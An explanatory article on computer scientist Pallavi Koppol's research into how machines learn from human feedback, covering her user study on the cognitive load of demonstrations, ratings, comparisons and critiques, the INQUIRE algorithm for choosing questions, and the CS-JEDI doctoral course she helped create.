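# Pallavi Koppol: research on how machines learn from people

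## Who is Pallavi Koppol, and what is her research about?

Pallavi Koppol is a computer scientist who studies how machines learn from people. She earned her doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, defending her thesis in 2023, and later became a research scientist at Databricks, a company that sells software for managing data and building AI systems. Her doctoral work examines how different ways of asking people for feedback affect the people who answer and what the machine learns. A machine's designers can ask a person to demonstrate a task, label an attempt as good or bad, choose the better of two attempts, or mark the part of an attempt that went well.

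Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021) observe in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* that designers often pick the format that gives the machine the most information and rarely examine how the people teaching it experience that format. People get tired, make mistakes and lean towards praise, so a format that looks efficient in theory could do worse in practice than one that requires less of them.

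### Reward functions, and learning them from people

A household robot that puts away the dishes needs a way to rank different ways of doing the job. Roboticists provide this with a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour so that the robot can choose actions that score higher. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, explains that a reward function has to capture both what the task is and how the robot should perform it, and that such functions are hard to design. In a kitchen, most of the difficulty is in specifying how the robot should put the dishes away.

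Suppose an engineer writes the rule by hand, giving one point for each plate in the cupboard and subtracting one for each minute taken. A careful run that puts away 20 plates in ten minutes scores 10. A hasty run that puts away 20 in four minutes scores 16, even if it chips three of them, because the rule has no term for chips. The engineer can add a penalty of *c* points per chipped plate, but then has to choose *c*. A family with heirloom china would want a different value from a family with plastic plates, and neither could easily name a number.

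Reward learning gets round this by inferring the reward function from what people show, choose, rate or correct. Show someone in the household videos of the two runs and ask which is better. With the penalty in place the careful run still scores 10, and the hasty one scores 16 − 3*c*. If the person picks the careful run, 10 must be greater than 16 − 3*c*, so *c* must be greater than 2. A single answer has removed every value from 0 to 2, and nobody had to think about points. (People misclick and change their minds, so practical systems usually treat an answer as making the low values less probable, without striking them out altogether.)

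In human-in-the-loop machine learning, people supply data or feedback while a system learns. In *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, Cui, Koppol and colleagues (2021) call it a widely adopted way of giving autonomous agents human knowledge. They single out the format of the human teacher's feedback as one of the design choices that affect how well it works.

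Koppol, Admoni and Simmons defined several terms for this exchange in a 2021 paper. A query is whatever the system presents to a person for a response, in this case the pair of videos, and the person's feedback is an annotation. The interaction type is the format of the exchange. An interaction session is a series of queries of one type, together with their annotations.

The person could have used the same dishes to teach the robot through quite different interaction types. They could give a demonstration by putting the plates away by hand while the robot records the movements. They could give a label by watching one run and rating it thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or a correction by taking hold of the robot's arm halfway through and steering it. Each type has a known weakness. Demonstrations can give a machine a lot of information, but a person can provide only so many and may not be very good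 at the task. A label can convey only as much as the label set allows, and people's ratings tend to be too generous and to drift over time. Comparisons like the one between the two runs are precise, and researchers have tended to assume that they take little effort, but each one provides only a little information.

Learning methods also differ in who decides what the person sees next. In passive learning, someone curates a training set and the system learns from whatever it contains. A manufacturer might collect thousands of labelled videos of dish-handling before selling any robots. In active learning, the system selects its own queries as it goes. After the first answer in the kitchen, *c* is known to be above 2, so a second comparison that could only reveal whether *c* is above 1 would waste the person's time. It is more useful to compare the careful run with one that takes five minutes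 and chips one plate. That run scores 15 − *c*, which beats the careful run only if *c* is below 5, and the first answer didn't settle whether it is.

These calculations treat the person as an oracle who knows the right answer and can give it equally well in any format. Koppol and colleagues drop that assumption and model the human teacher as an agent who makes decisions, sometimes imperfectly. One reason for imperfection is cognitive load, the share of working memory that a task takes up. Psychologists have found that people become more easily distracted and perform worse as load rises, and that the way a task is presented can raise or lower it. Koppol's user study tested whether interaction types differ in cognitive load, and found that marking the good part of an attempt demanded the most effort. The paper suggests that a more burdened teacher is likely to provide worse training data.

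### A computer science student in a robotics lab

Koppol did this work in the Human And Robot Partners (HARP) Lab, which Henny Admoni leads. The lab is part of Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, but Koppol's doctorate was in the Computer Science Department. When the lab welcomed four new graduate students on its news page in October 2018, it labeled Koppol "PhD CSD" and the other three "RI", for the Robotics Institute.

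The HARP Lab builds robots that help people through social and physical contact, such as robot arms for people with motor impairments, tutors, and therapy assistants. This helps explain why a computer scientist there would measure people's mental effort. Admoni writes on her Carnegie Mellon University staff page that she builds mathematically rigorous algorithms on top of research into human behaviour, and that her background includes cognitive psychology. Koppol's papers also combine formal models with experiments on people.

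The first project that the HARP Lab's news links to Koppol was about self-assessment in robots, meaning a robot's ability to judge how well it can do a task. The lab joined the project in May 2018, together with Brigham Young University, Tufts University and the University of Massachusetts Lowell, and the US Office of Naval Research backed it. In August 2019 Koppol travelled to Lowell with two fellow students, Sarthak Ahuja and Michael Lee, to combine their research with that of the partner universities. The lab does not describe her part in the project. Self-assessment overlaps with active learning, since a system that selects useful queries also needs to estimate where it is likely to go wrong, but it would be a guess to say that this is how she came to the subject.

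Koppol gained collaborators through the project. In April 2020 Tesca Fitzgerald, who was finishing a doctorate on robots that use human guidance to transfer what they have learned between tasks, joined as a postdoctoral researcher on self-assessment. She divided her time between Admoni's lab and the groups of Reid Simmons and Aaron Steinfeld. All four co-wrote the 2021 survey of human-in-the-loop learning with Koppol, and Simmons and Admoni co-wrote every conference paper from Koppol's doctorate.

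Later in April 2020 she gave a short talk on her own topic, "human-centered interactive learning", at a Carnegie Mellon symposium on AI and social good. That July a workshop accepted her first paper on reward learning. In April 2021 she gave her speaking qualifier, a doctoral milestone, titled "Learning with People". That month the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) accepted two of her papers.

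Her thesis proposal, "Interactive Learning of Individual Human Preferences", followed in May 2022. On 1 September 2023, the HARP Lab announced that she had successfully defended her thesis, by then titled "Interactive Machine Learning from Humans: Knowledge Sharing via Mutual Feedback". Judging by the titles alone, the subject had widened from what a machine can learn about one person to how people and machines exchange information.

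### The CS-JEDI course

Koppol also helped create CS-JEDI: Justice, Equity, Diversity and Inclusion in Computer Science, a course that new doctoral students in her department now have to take. The effort began in August 2020, when a few doctoral students informally surveyed their peers about life in the department. Flanigan, Joshi and colleagues (2023) report in *CS-JEDI* that about 25 students shared some 40 anecdotes, including accounts of sexism, racism, homophobia and harassment. Many had kept quiet because they did not know where to turn or feared that others would think them oversensitive.

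The students responded with a six-week course that takes less than three hours a week. Each week has one theme, such as how a policy meant to be neutral can still perpetuate inequality, or how to look after one's mental health during a doctorate. Students first research one aspect of the theme on their own. In class they hear a guest lecture, then discuss what they found, first with others who studied the same aspect and then in mixed groups. Doctoral students do most of the teaching, partly so that the class feels free to question the material.

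Fifteen doctoral students did most of the work of building the course, putting in more than 2,500 hours in total. Flanigan and colleagues name Koppol in their acknowledgements as a member of the working group that created the curriculum. She is not one of the paper's four authors, and the paper does not describe each member's contribution. In April 2022 Carnegie Mellon gave all fifteen students its Graduate Student Service Award. The Piper's *CMU Honors its Best in Education* (2022) lists Koppol among the winners and reports that other departments and universities were looking at the course as a model.

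The full course first ran in spring 2022. Only 30 per cent of the students in the evaluation said they would have taken such a course by choice, but 63 per cent were glad to have taken it. The share who were glad was 81 per cent among students who described themselves as belonging to a marginalised group and 50 per cent among international students. These are small numbers from a single class of 34. The team also excluded two responses as unreliable because both students reported losing as much knowledge as the form allowed and complained in their comments about having to take part. If neither was glad to have taken the course, including them would lower the 63 per cent to about 59, which would not change the overall result much. The department has continued the course, with three further runs recorded by the CS-JEDI Project, which offers the teaching materials under an open licence.

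### Publications and the move to Databricks

Koppol's academic output is small and keeps closely to one subject. ML Anthology's *Koppol, Pallavi*, an entry in an index of machine-learning papers, has three conference papers, to which the lab's news adds a workshop paper and the thesis:

- *Iterative Interactive Reward Learning* (2020), for a workshop on participatory approaches to machine learning at the International Conference on Machine Learning.
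- *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (2021), with Admoni and Simmons, at IJCAI. This is the user study, and the only one of the three conference papers with Koppol as first author.
- *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (2021), in the survey track at IJCAI, with Yuchen Cui as first author.
- *INQUIRE* (2022), at the Conference on Robot Learning, with Fitzgerald as first author, on how a robot can select informative queries.
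- *Interactive Machine Learning from Humans* (2023), her doctoral thesis.

Her later work is in industry and concerns language models. *Benchmarking Domain Intelligence*, an episode of Databricks' podcast *Data Brew*, introduces her as a research scientist at the company, and in it she discusses how to test these models on the tasks of particular businesses. She has also worked on AI judges, which score the output of other AI systems, and on matching their scores to those of human experts.

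The episode page is undated, so it doesn't show when she joined Databricks or whether she still has that job in late 2026. Neither the company's page nor the lab's news includes her education before Carnegie Mellon or her thesis committee members.

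## Which ways of teaching a machine are hardest for people?

In Koppol's 2021 user study, people found it hardest to mark the good part of a machine's work, whether they were judging simulated spacecraft landings or photo captions. They found it easy to give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They also found demonstrations easy, which the researchers had not expected. Studies from 2025 and 2026 support some of these findings, but in those studies a teacher's effort also depended heavily on the tool, the length of the material and the number of questions.

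### The teacher as a decision-maker

Koppol and colleagues describe teaching as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent making a series of decisions. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the chance of each next state after the agent acts, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. A spacecraft's state, for example, might be its position, speed and tilt. Firing an engine changes the state, and a soft landing earns a reward. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time.

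Roboticists usually treat the machine as the agent. Koppol and colleagues add a second process in which the person is the agent and acts on the machine. The state is what the person can see of the machine's current condition. The actions are the responses the interaction type allows, so a thumbs-up question offers two. The transition is whatever the machine does with the response. In a neural network, this could be a step of gradient descent, which slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce its error, and the person may know nothing about it. The reward rises as the machine's output gets closer to what the person wants.

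On this view, someone who gives a bad landing a thumbs-down has taken an action, and the next landing shows them the result. The model also separates the interaction type from the learning algorithm, since the same thumbs-down could train many kinds of machine. But the model plays little part in the experiment. The researchers prepared the landings by hand, so participants never saw a machine improve in response to their answers.

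### Four features and four archetypes

Koppol and colleagues describe each interaction type with four numbers:

- **Query size:** how many of the machine's actions the person has to look at.
- **Response size:** how many actions the person gives in return.
- **Intervention options:** how many ways the person has of choosing which moments to respond to. This is zero if they have to respond to the attempt as a whole.
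- **Response choice space:** how many different answers the person could give.

If a landing lasts five time steps and the pilot picks one of four controls at each step, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible demonstrations. Someone critiquing a finished landing can mark each step as good or leave it unmarked, which makes 2⁵ = 32 possible critiques. A thumbs-up question and a choice between two landings each have two possible answers, but the person has to watch twice as much to choose between landings.

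| Archetype | Typical request | Query size | Response size | Intervention options | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing | Fly a landing yourself | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1,024 |
| Categorizing | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down? | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Sorting | Which of these two is better? | 10 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Evaluating | Which steps were good? | 5 | 0 to 5 | 32 | 32 |

Most of the archetypes cover several formats. Sorting includes longer rankings, and a person could put four landings in 24 different orders. Evaluating means responding to particular parts of an attempt, and it includes corrections, in which the person also replaces the faulty steps. The name can mislead, because *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, by Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, uses "evaluation" for scores and ratings, which Koppol would call Categorizing.

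The researchers expected cognitive load to rise with response size and response choice space. Based on the numbers in the table, Showing should be the hardest, followed by Evaluating, Sorting and Categorizing.

### The experiment

Koppol and colleagues recruited 150 people through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. After discarding partial and duplicate entries, they had 144 participants, 72 for each of two tasks. Each participant used all four interaction types on one task. The researchers varied the order so that practice or fatigue would not favour any type. Participants practised each type before answering five questions with it.

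In the landing task, the spacecraft had to land upright between two flag posts. For Showing, participants flew it with four keyboard controls. For Categorizing, they watched a video of a landing and gave it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and for Sorting, they picked the better of two videos. For Evaluating, they dragged the two ends of a slider to select the best portion of one video.

The captioning task used 20 photographs. Participants typed a one-word caption, gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a suggested caption, or chose the better of two. For Evaluating, they saw a photograph with a caption and used a grid to select the parts of the picture that best justified it.

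The study measured cognitive load in two ways. While they worked, participants pressed a key whenever a coloured circle turned pink. A more demanding main task should leave less working memory for the circle and so slow their reactions. Participants also rated their mental effort on a nine-point scale after each set of questions. The researchers timed every answer and asked how confident the participant was in it. They measured usability with single questions from two standard questionnaires, the NASA Task Load Index and the System Usability Scale. At the end, everyone ranked the four types, and the researchers combined the rankings with a Condorcet method, which compares the options in pairs.

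The table lists the statistically significant differences, along with the preference rankings.

| Measure | Lunar landing | Image captioning |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction to the circle | Slower in Showing than in Categorizing | Fastest in Evaluating |
| Reported mental effort | Highest in Evaluating; higher in Sorting than in Categorizing | Highest in Evaluating |
| Time per answer | Longest in Evaluating; longer in Sorting than in Showing or Categorizing | Longest in Evaluating |
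| Confidence in each answer | Higher in Showing and Categorizing than in Sorting and Evaluating | Highest in Showing, then Categorizing |
| Frustration, complexity and ease of use | Evaluating worst on all three | Evaluating worst on all three; Sorting more needlessly complex than Categorizing |
| Preference, best to worst | Showing, Sorting, Categorizing, Evaluating | Categorizing, Sorting, Showing, Evaluating |

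Participants in both tasks rated Evaluating poorly on nearly every measure. The other two types in which people respond to a machine's work also roughly follow the expected order, with Sorting somewhat harder than Categorizing. Showing does not fit that order at all, because people found it among the easiest even though it has by far the most possible answers.

Koppol and colleagues suggest that people take mental shortcuts. Someone landing a spacecraft makes one small choice at a time, each with four options, rather than comparing all 1,024 possible flights. Similarly, someone captioning a photograph of a dog doesn't run through every word they know. If this is right, the number of possible answers doesn't reliably indicate how many a person considers.

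In the landing task, people preferred Sorting to Categorizing, even though they rated Sorting as more effortful and took longer over it. The researchers conclude from their measures that Categorizing is preferable to Sorting, but the landing group's ranking doesn't support that.

### Doubts about the results

The two measures of cognitive load, reported mental effort and reaction time, gave conflicting results. In the captioning task, people said that Evaluating took the most mental effort, but they reacted to the circle fastest during it. In the landing task, people reacted more slowly during Showing than during Categorizing, so the claim that Showing is among the least demanding types is based on what they reported.

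One explanation the researchers offer is that people spent longer on the harder tasks and so had more chances to respond to the circle. Another is that the measures capture different things. *Distribution of Cognitive Load in Web Search* (2010) draws on a framework in which people's own ratings reflect the overall load of a task, while a secondary task measures the load at a given moment. A person who spends a long time selecting squares on a grid may never be very busy at any one moment and still find the task a chore. Flying the spacecraft also required the keyboard, which people needed for responding to the circle too, so their reactions there could have been slow partly because their fingers were already busy.

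The test statistics for reported mental effort also seem to be misprinted. They are almost zero, which would mean practically no difference between the interaction types, but the text beside them reports a highly significant difference. They look like p-values printed in the wrong place. With four interaction types, the statistic must be above about 16 to reach the stated significance, and the statistics for frustration are 27 and 51. The pairwise comparisons all show differences in the same direction, so the direction of the result is probably right.

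A more serious limit is that the study used only the simplest version of each type. The researchers assumed that people's attitudes would differ even between simple versions, and the results support this. But people's attitudes to two-way choices may be a poor guide to their attitudes to ranking ten items, and the study didn't test corrections. The Evaluating task was also narrower than a full critique, because the slider could select only one continuous stretch. With five time steps, it allowed 15 possible answers instead of 32.

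The particular questions used may have made Evaluating harder and more frustrating. Half of the prepared landings were failures, and it is not obvious which part of a crash is best. If a suggested caption was wrong, no part of the photograph justified it. Asking people to mark the worst part of a crash might have worked better.

Koppol and colleagues suggest, based on earlier psychology research, that people give worse data when teaching takes more effort. Their study did not test this, since they recorded people's answers but did not report how good the answers were or train a machine on them.

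### Later evidence on demonstrations

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) supports the surprising result about Showing, at least for mental effort. It compared 12 people who chose between pairs of simulated robot movements with 12 others who had physically guided a robot arm in an earlier study. The comparisons were far less physically demanding, at 3.8 against 31.7 on the NASA Task Load Index. Without physical demand, the workload scores were 20.1 and 22.7, a difference well within chance. With groups this small, a moderate difference could easily go undetected, but the result doesn't support the common assumption that comparisons are mentally easier.

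How hard a demonstration is also depends on the equipment. In *DexDirect* (2026), people who moved a robot arm directly by hand reported an average workload of 2.01, compared with 3.08 and 3.81 for two remote-control systems. Most of the difference was in mental effort, because people moving the arm by hand didn't have to translate their own movements into the robot's. Koppol's participants had very simple controls, with only four keys to press.

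Some people avoid demonstrations when they have an alternative. Beierling, Beierling and Vollmer (2025), in *The power of combined modalities in interactive robot learning*, asked 33 people with no experience of the robot to teach it minigolf. Eighteen of them could demonstrate a swing by moving the robot's arm, compare swings, mark swings as good or bad, and adjust the robot's speed. Only two completed a demonstration. The sample is small and the study doesn't isolate effort as the reason, but the result is evidence against the idea that Showing is generally easy.

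A study of natural language feedback gives a closer parallel to Koppol's result with the lander, because here too an enormous number of possible answers did not make the task feel hard. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) asked ten adults with paralysis how an assistive robot should behave in a kitchen. They gave feedback in their own words, filled in a fixed-option questionnaire, and compared pairs of robot settings. On average, free comments took two minutes longer than the questionnaire but were less mentally and physically demanding.

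### Later evidence on ratings and comparisons

In the same study, full coverage required 153 comparisons, and participants had completed about 41 when the researchers stopped them after 30 minutes. They reported a much heavier workload for comparisons than for free comments, which took about six minutes. Much of that difference comes from the number of questions, so it is weak evidence of how hard a single comparison is. Koppol's participants answered only five questions of each type.

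Whether ratings are easier than comparisons depends on the type of rating. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) cites evidence that ratings can be cheaper and easier to give, in line with Koppol's result, though comparisons are better at separating the top few items. But Beierling and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people found it easier to compare two robot movements than to score each one, because they had to keep their scores consistent. A thumbs-up requires much less of this consistency than a numerical score, so Koppol's result for thumbs-up ratings may not hold for numerical ones.

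Feedback that is easy to give may not save people effort overall. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that binary ratings are quick, but each one carries little information, so the machine needs more of them.

### Later evidence on marking the good and bad parts

Some of the difficulty Koppol's participants had with Evaluating may come from having to choose exact positions on a slider. In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025), people who set limits with sliders rated the mental effort at 3.75, compared with 2.75 for choosing between pairs and 2.25 for a full ranking. The researchers attribute this partly to the sliders, which require exact numbers. *PrioriTouch* (2025) has a similar result from 11 people who gave a robot feedback about physical contact. They found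 it less mentally demanding to describe what they wanted than to set magnitudes, and ten of them preferred describing. Koppol's landing task used a slider only for Evaluating, so its results don't separate the effort of judging from the effort of placing the handles.

Marking parts seems to add proportionally much less work with text. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked people to read two long AI responses, highlight what they liked and disliked, tick reasons and choose the better response. This took 455 seconds on average, 9 per cent longer than the 419 seconds for the choice alone. The highlighting adds little because people have to read both responses closely for either task. A landing is much quicker to judge as a whole, so marking its parts is a larger share of the work.

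Corrections may even be the easiest option. In *onPanda* (2026), three annotators used a tool that let them fix an AI's text at the point where it went wrong, and rated their workload at 3.1 out of 10, compared with 5.4 and 6.8 for two other annotation tools. One annotator complained that ranking meant keeping a very long text in mind. Corrections belong to Koppol's Evaluating archetype, so her result would suggest the opposite, but ratings of whole tools by three people are not conclusive.

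### Does more effort mean worse feedback?

CH-Wang and colleagues found that having people highlight good and bad passages took longer than having them only choose between responses, but produced better training data. They had a language model rewrite the passages that people disliked, then trained it to prefer each rewrite to the version before. In head-to-head comparisons by human judges, the resulting model earned an Elo rating of 1634, compared with 1465 for a model trained only on people's choices. The first model had more training examples, but a version trained on the same number as the second still scored 1620. The highlights produced better data even though annotators barely agreed on which passages to mark. They were free to leave good and bad passages unmarked, so two people could correctly highlight different problems.

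In the slider study, too, people reported more effort with sliders than with pairwise choices and ended up with better outcomes. The results of *CQA-Eval* (2025) were more mixed. Experts assessing answers to clinical questions reported more effort with detailed ratings (4.83) than with coarse ones (4.00). With detailed ratings, inter-rater reliability (agreement corrected for chance) rose from 0.74 to about 0.9 on whether an answer was correct, but fell from 0.71 to about 0.3 on whether it was relevant.

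Merker and colleagues came closer to testing Koppol's concern, because they kept the format the same. Twelve people compared pairs of robot movements, sometimes after a short explanation of which feature the robot was unsure about. With the explanation, they reported a lower workload, and the robot learned a more accurate reward function. This is consistent with the idea that load harms feedback. But the explanation also told people what to look at, which could have improved their answers even if the task had felt just as hard.

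## How should a machine choose what to ask a person?

A robot that can use several interaction types has to choose the type and content of each question. For example, it could ask for a demonstration or show two videos, and if it shows videos, it has to pick which two. Koppol worked on this problem with Tesca Fitzgerald and others. Their main answer was INQUIRE, an algorithm that estimates how much the robot would learn from each possible question and selects the best one. It worked well with simulated teachers, but there is little evidence from real people, and it accounts for human effort using example values that the researchers chose.

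### The workshop paper and the survey

Koppol's first paper on reward learning was *Iterative Interactive Reward Learning*, which the HARP Lab announced in July 2020. It was a paper for the workshop *Participatory Approaches to Machine Learning*, which took papers of up to four pages and published no proceedings. The organisers, Kulynych, Madras and colleagues (2020), wanted the people affected by machine-learning systems to have more power over those systems. Reward learning fits that aim because it lets users, as well as engineers, decide what counts as good behaviour.

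The 2021 survey *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* presents a graph of how a designer's choice of interaction type affects what a machine learns. Koppol and Yuchen Cui of the University of Texas at Austin contributed equally to it, and their co-authors were Fitzgerald, Henny Admoni, Scott Niekum, Reid Simmons and Aaron Steinfeld.

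The graph begins with the problem specification, meaning the system's goals and limits. The designer picks an interaction type to suit it. That choice determines what form an answer takes and how the algorithm converts it into training data. It also affects how well the person can teach, and so how good the answers are. The quantity, noise and variety of the data then affect how well the finished system works on familiar and new problems.

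The survey's running example is a warehouse robot that restocks shelves. Suppose it has to learn to grip unfamiliar objects without collisions, and its designer chooses Sorting, so the robot shows a worker two ways of gripping a box and asks which is better. The algorithm converts the answer into a constraint that the chosen grip must have the higher reward. But if both grips are equally bad, the worker will struggle to choose and can't indicate how the robot should have held the box. A near-random answer adds noise to the data, and the robot may fumble the next unfamiliar object. Letting the worker answer "neither is better" would reduce the noise, but the robot still wouldn't learn how to grip the box well.

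Cui, Koppol and their co-authors noted that nobody had directly studied how differences in people's effort affect what a machine learns. They also called for a standard measure of the burden of teaching, because time alone leaves out too much and people's own ratings of mental effort vary widely.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) had already proposed a single framework for interpreting different kinds of feedback in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, including demonstrations, comparisons and even a person switching the robot off. According to the survey, their work provides a way to choose between types of feedback based on the information each type provides, but it assumes that people give optimal answers.

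### How INQUIRE represents the robot's uncertainty

*INQUIRE* (2023) describes the first algorithm to make this kind of selection across several interaction types. Fitzgerald, by then at Yale, was first author and Koppol second, followed by Patrick Callaghan, Russell Wong, Reid Simmons, Oliver Kroemer and Henny Admoni. The paper doesn't list their individual contributions.

INQUIRE assumes that the reward of a trajectory *t* is a weighted sum of its features:

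r(*t*) = φ(*t*) · ω

Here φ(*t*) is a list of measurements and ω is a list of weights. For the robot putting away dishes, the measurements could be plates put away, minutes taken and plates chipped. The robot can measure all three, but it doesn't know how much each one matters to this household.

INQUIRE therefore keeps *M* guesses at ω and scales each to length 1, so they differ only in how they balance the features. The more the guesses differ, the less certain the robot is about what the person wants.

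### Putting different questions on one scale

A demonstration and a thumbs-up look very different, but INQUIRE treats both as choices that accept some trajectories and reject others.

| Answer | What the robot presents | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Only a starting state | The person's trajectory | All other trajectories |
| Preference | Two trajectories | The one chosen | The other one |
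| Correction | One trajectory | The person's version | The robot's version |
| Thumbs-up | One trajectory | That trajectory | All others |
| Thumbs-down | One trajectory | All others | That trajectory |

There may be infinitely many possible trajectories, so INQUIRE works with a random sample of *N* from the robot's current state. For each guess at the weights, it then estimates how likely each answer would be:

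P(*c* | ω) = (sum of exp(β r(*t*)) over accepted trajectories) ÷ (the same sum over accepted and rejected trajectories)

In the Boltzmann-rational model, people usually choose the better option but make more mistakes when the options are close. The number β sets how reliable they are, and Fitzgerald and colleagues used 20 for every interaction type. If one trajectory's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, the model gives an 88 per cent chance that the person will prefer it. At a difference of 0.3, the chance is above 99 per cent.

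INQUIRE adjusts its estimate of whether a person will give a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, because a thumbs-down covers every trajectory except the one shown. It compares the chance that the person would have demonstrated that trajectory with the average chance for the others. *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning* (Callaghan, 2023) gives the derivation. Suppose there are 50 sampled trajectories and a 4 per cent chance that the person would demonstrate the one shown. The other 49 share the remaining 96 per cent, about 2 per cent each, so the estimated chance of a thumbs-up is 4 ÷ (4 + 2), or about 67 per cent.

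All these calculations use exp(β r(*t*)) for each trajectory and each guess, so INQUIRE computes these values once and reuses them for every interaction type. This saves computation, since even 50 trajectories make 1,225 possible pairs for a preference question.

### Selecting a question

INQUIRE scores each question by its information gain, the expected drop in the robot's uncertainty after it hears the answer. If P̄(*c*) is the average probability of answer *c* across all the guesses, the gain is:

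Gain = (1/*M*) × the sum, over every answer *c* and every guess ω, of P(*c* | ω) × log₂(P(*c* | ω) ÷ P̄(*c*))

(The paper leaves out the factor 1/*M* when it ranks questions, since it is the same for all of them.)

A question is useful when the robot's guesses predict different answers to it. Suppose the robot has four guesses and is considering whether to show the person the careful run and the hasty run from the kitchen. If two guesses predict with certainty that the person will choose the careful run and two predict the hasty one, the answer will rule out half the guesses, a gain of 1 bit. If all four predict the careful run, the gain is zero, because the robot can already predict the answer. The gain is also zero if all four give each run a 50% chance. The robot can't predict the answer then, but neither answer would favour one guess over another.

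A question with two possible answers provides at most 1 bit of information. A demonstration can provide more, since it picks out one trajectory from many. But a second demonstration from the same starting state will probably look much like the first, so it may add almost no information.

INQUIRE finds the most informative question of each type, then picks the best of these. It looks only one answer ahead, so it could miss a question that is valuable mainly for what it lets the robot ask next.

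INQUIRE's published formula for corrections has a problem because it compares each possible correction only with the robot's original attempt. Information gain requires the probabilities of all possible answers to add up to 1, but with 100 sampled trajectories they add up to 50 on average, which should greatly inflate the score for corrections. But in three of the four tests, INQUIRE didn't favour corrections when all question types were assigned the same cost, so the code may handle them differently from the paper.

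### Learning from the answer

After each answer, INQUIRE looks for weights that make all the answers so far as likely as possible. It starts from *M* new random guesses and improves each one in small steps by gradient ascent. For every type except the thumbs-up and thumbs-down, each answer adjusts the weight of a feature *j* in proportion to:

β × (feature *j* in the accepted trajectory − the value of feature *j* that the current guess predicts)

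If the person keeps choosing runs with fewer chipped plates than a guess predicts, INQUIRE counts chips more heavily against a run. After the last question, it averages the guesses to get its final weights.

Callaghan explains that while the robot was still asking questions, the team stopped these improvements early to keep the guesses spread out. The robot's apparent uncertainty therefore depends on when the algorithm stops as well as on what people have told it, so a different stopping rule could lead to different questions.

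### Allowing for the person's effort

INQUIRE can also take account of what a question costs the person. It divides the information gain of each type's best question by the logarithm of that type's cost, λ:

Score = information gain ÷ log(λ)

Fitzgerald and colleagues assigned costs of 20 to a demonstration, 15 to a correction, 10 to a preference and 5 to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They present these as an example and expect the right costs to depend on the setting. The costs don't come from Koppol's user study. Demonstrations have the highest cost, although her participants found them among the easiest types.

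Taking the logarithm reduces the effect of time on the choice. As an invented example, suppose a demonstration would provide 1.2 bits and take 20 seconds, while a preference would provide 0.5 bits and take 5 seconds. The demonstration provides more information in total, but the preference provides more per second (0.10 bits compared with 0.06). INQUIRE's rule still favors the demonstration, which scores 1.2 ÷ ln 20 ≈ 0.40, compared with 0.5 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 0.31 for the preference. The preference would have to provide more than about 0.64 bits to score higher.

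The unit of time also affects the result. In seconds, the rule reduces a fourfold difference in time to a factor of about 1.9. In milliseconds, the factor would be only 1.2. In minutes, both costs would be below 1 and their logarithms negative, so a more informative question would get a worse score. This did not affect the published tests, where every cost was well above 1, but it could affect a designer who replaced the example costs with measured times. Dividing by the time instead of its logarithm would avoid the problem.

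### Tests with simulated teachers

Fitzgerald and colleagues tested INQUIRE on four simulated problems:

| Problem | What the robot had to learn | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter estimation | A random list of weights, with no physical task | 8 |
| Linear dynamical system | How to control a simple robot and reach a goal position | 8 |
| Lunar lander | How to land upright on the pad efficiently | 4 |
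| Pizza arrangement | How to space toppings evenly on the left half of a pizza | 4 |

All the answers came from an oracle, a program given the true weights. For a demonstration, it gave the best trajectory from a random sample. For a preference, it chose the better of two trajectories. For a correction, it searched for a large improvement that stayed close to the robot's attempt. It gave a thumbs-up only if an attempt was at least as good as roughly three-quarters of its sample.

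Each test consisted of ten runs of 20 questions. The researchers compared INQUIRE with four systems that each used a single interaction type, and with DemPref, an earlier method that asks for three demonstrations and then asks only for preferences. They measured the angle between the learned and true weights, and how well the robot performed from ten new starting states. In some tests the robot started from a new state for each question, and in others it always started from the same one.

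When all question types were set to take the same effort, INQUIRE usually asked for one demonstration and then switched to preferences, though it occasionally asked for another demonstration in the lander task. In the parameter estimation task, the researchers didn't allow demonstrations because a demonstration would have given away the answer, so INQUIRE asked for corrections for the first 14 to 18 questions and then for preferences. When the researchers included example values for the effort each type takes, INQUIRE asked for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down more often.

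On average across the problems, INQUIRE learned the most accurate weights and led to the best robot performance. Its advantage was clearest when the starting state never changed. DemPref still asked for three demonstrations then, though the second and third were likely to repeat the first. INQUIRE also learned the most accurate weights, on average, for the total effort its questions required.

These results are good, but the oracle behaved almost exactly as the algorithm assumes. It scored trajectories with the same features as the robot and made no errors from misclicks or boredom. Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge that real people make mistakes, and that the harm probably depends on the interaction type. A clumsy demonstration may still show roughly what to do, but a mistaken thumbs-down gives the robot the opposite of the intended feedback. They suggest using a different β for each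 interaction type.

### A follow-up with real people

Callaghan's master's thesis, from November 2023, includes a second project in which a robot selects questions by information gain but ignores the burden of answering them. The project compares three forms of reward function. With the first, the robot learns only how much each feature matters. With the second, it also learns a target value for each feature. With the third, the grid form, it chooses between low, middle and high values. Simulated teachers used the same three forms, giving nine pairings of teacher and robot.

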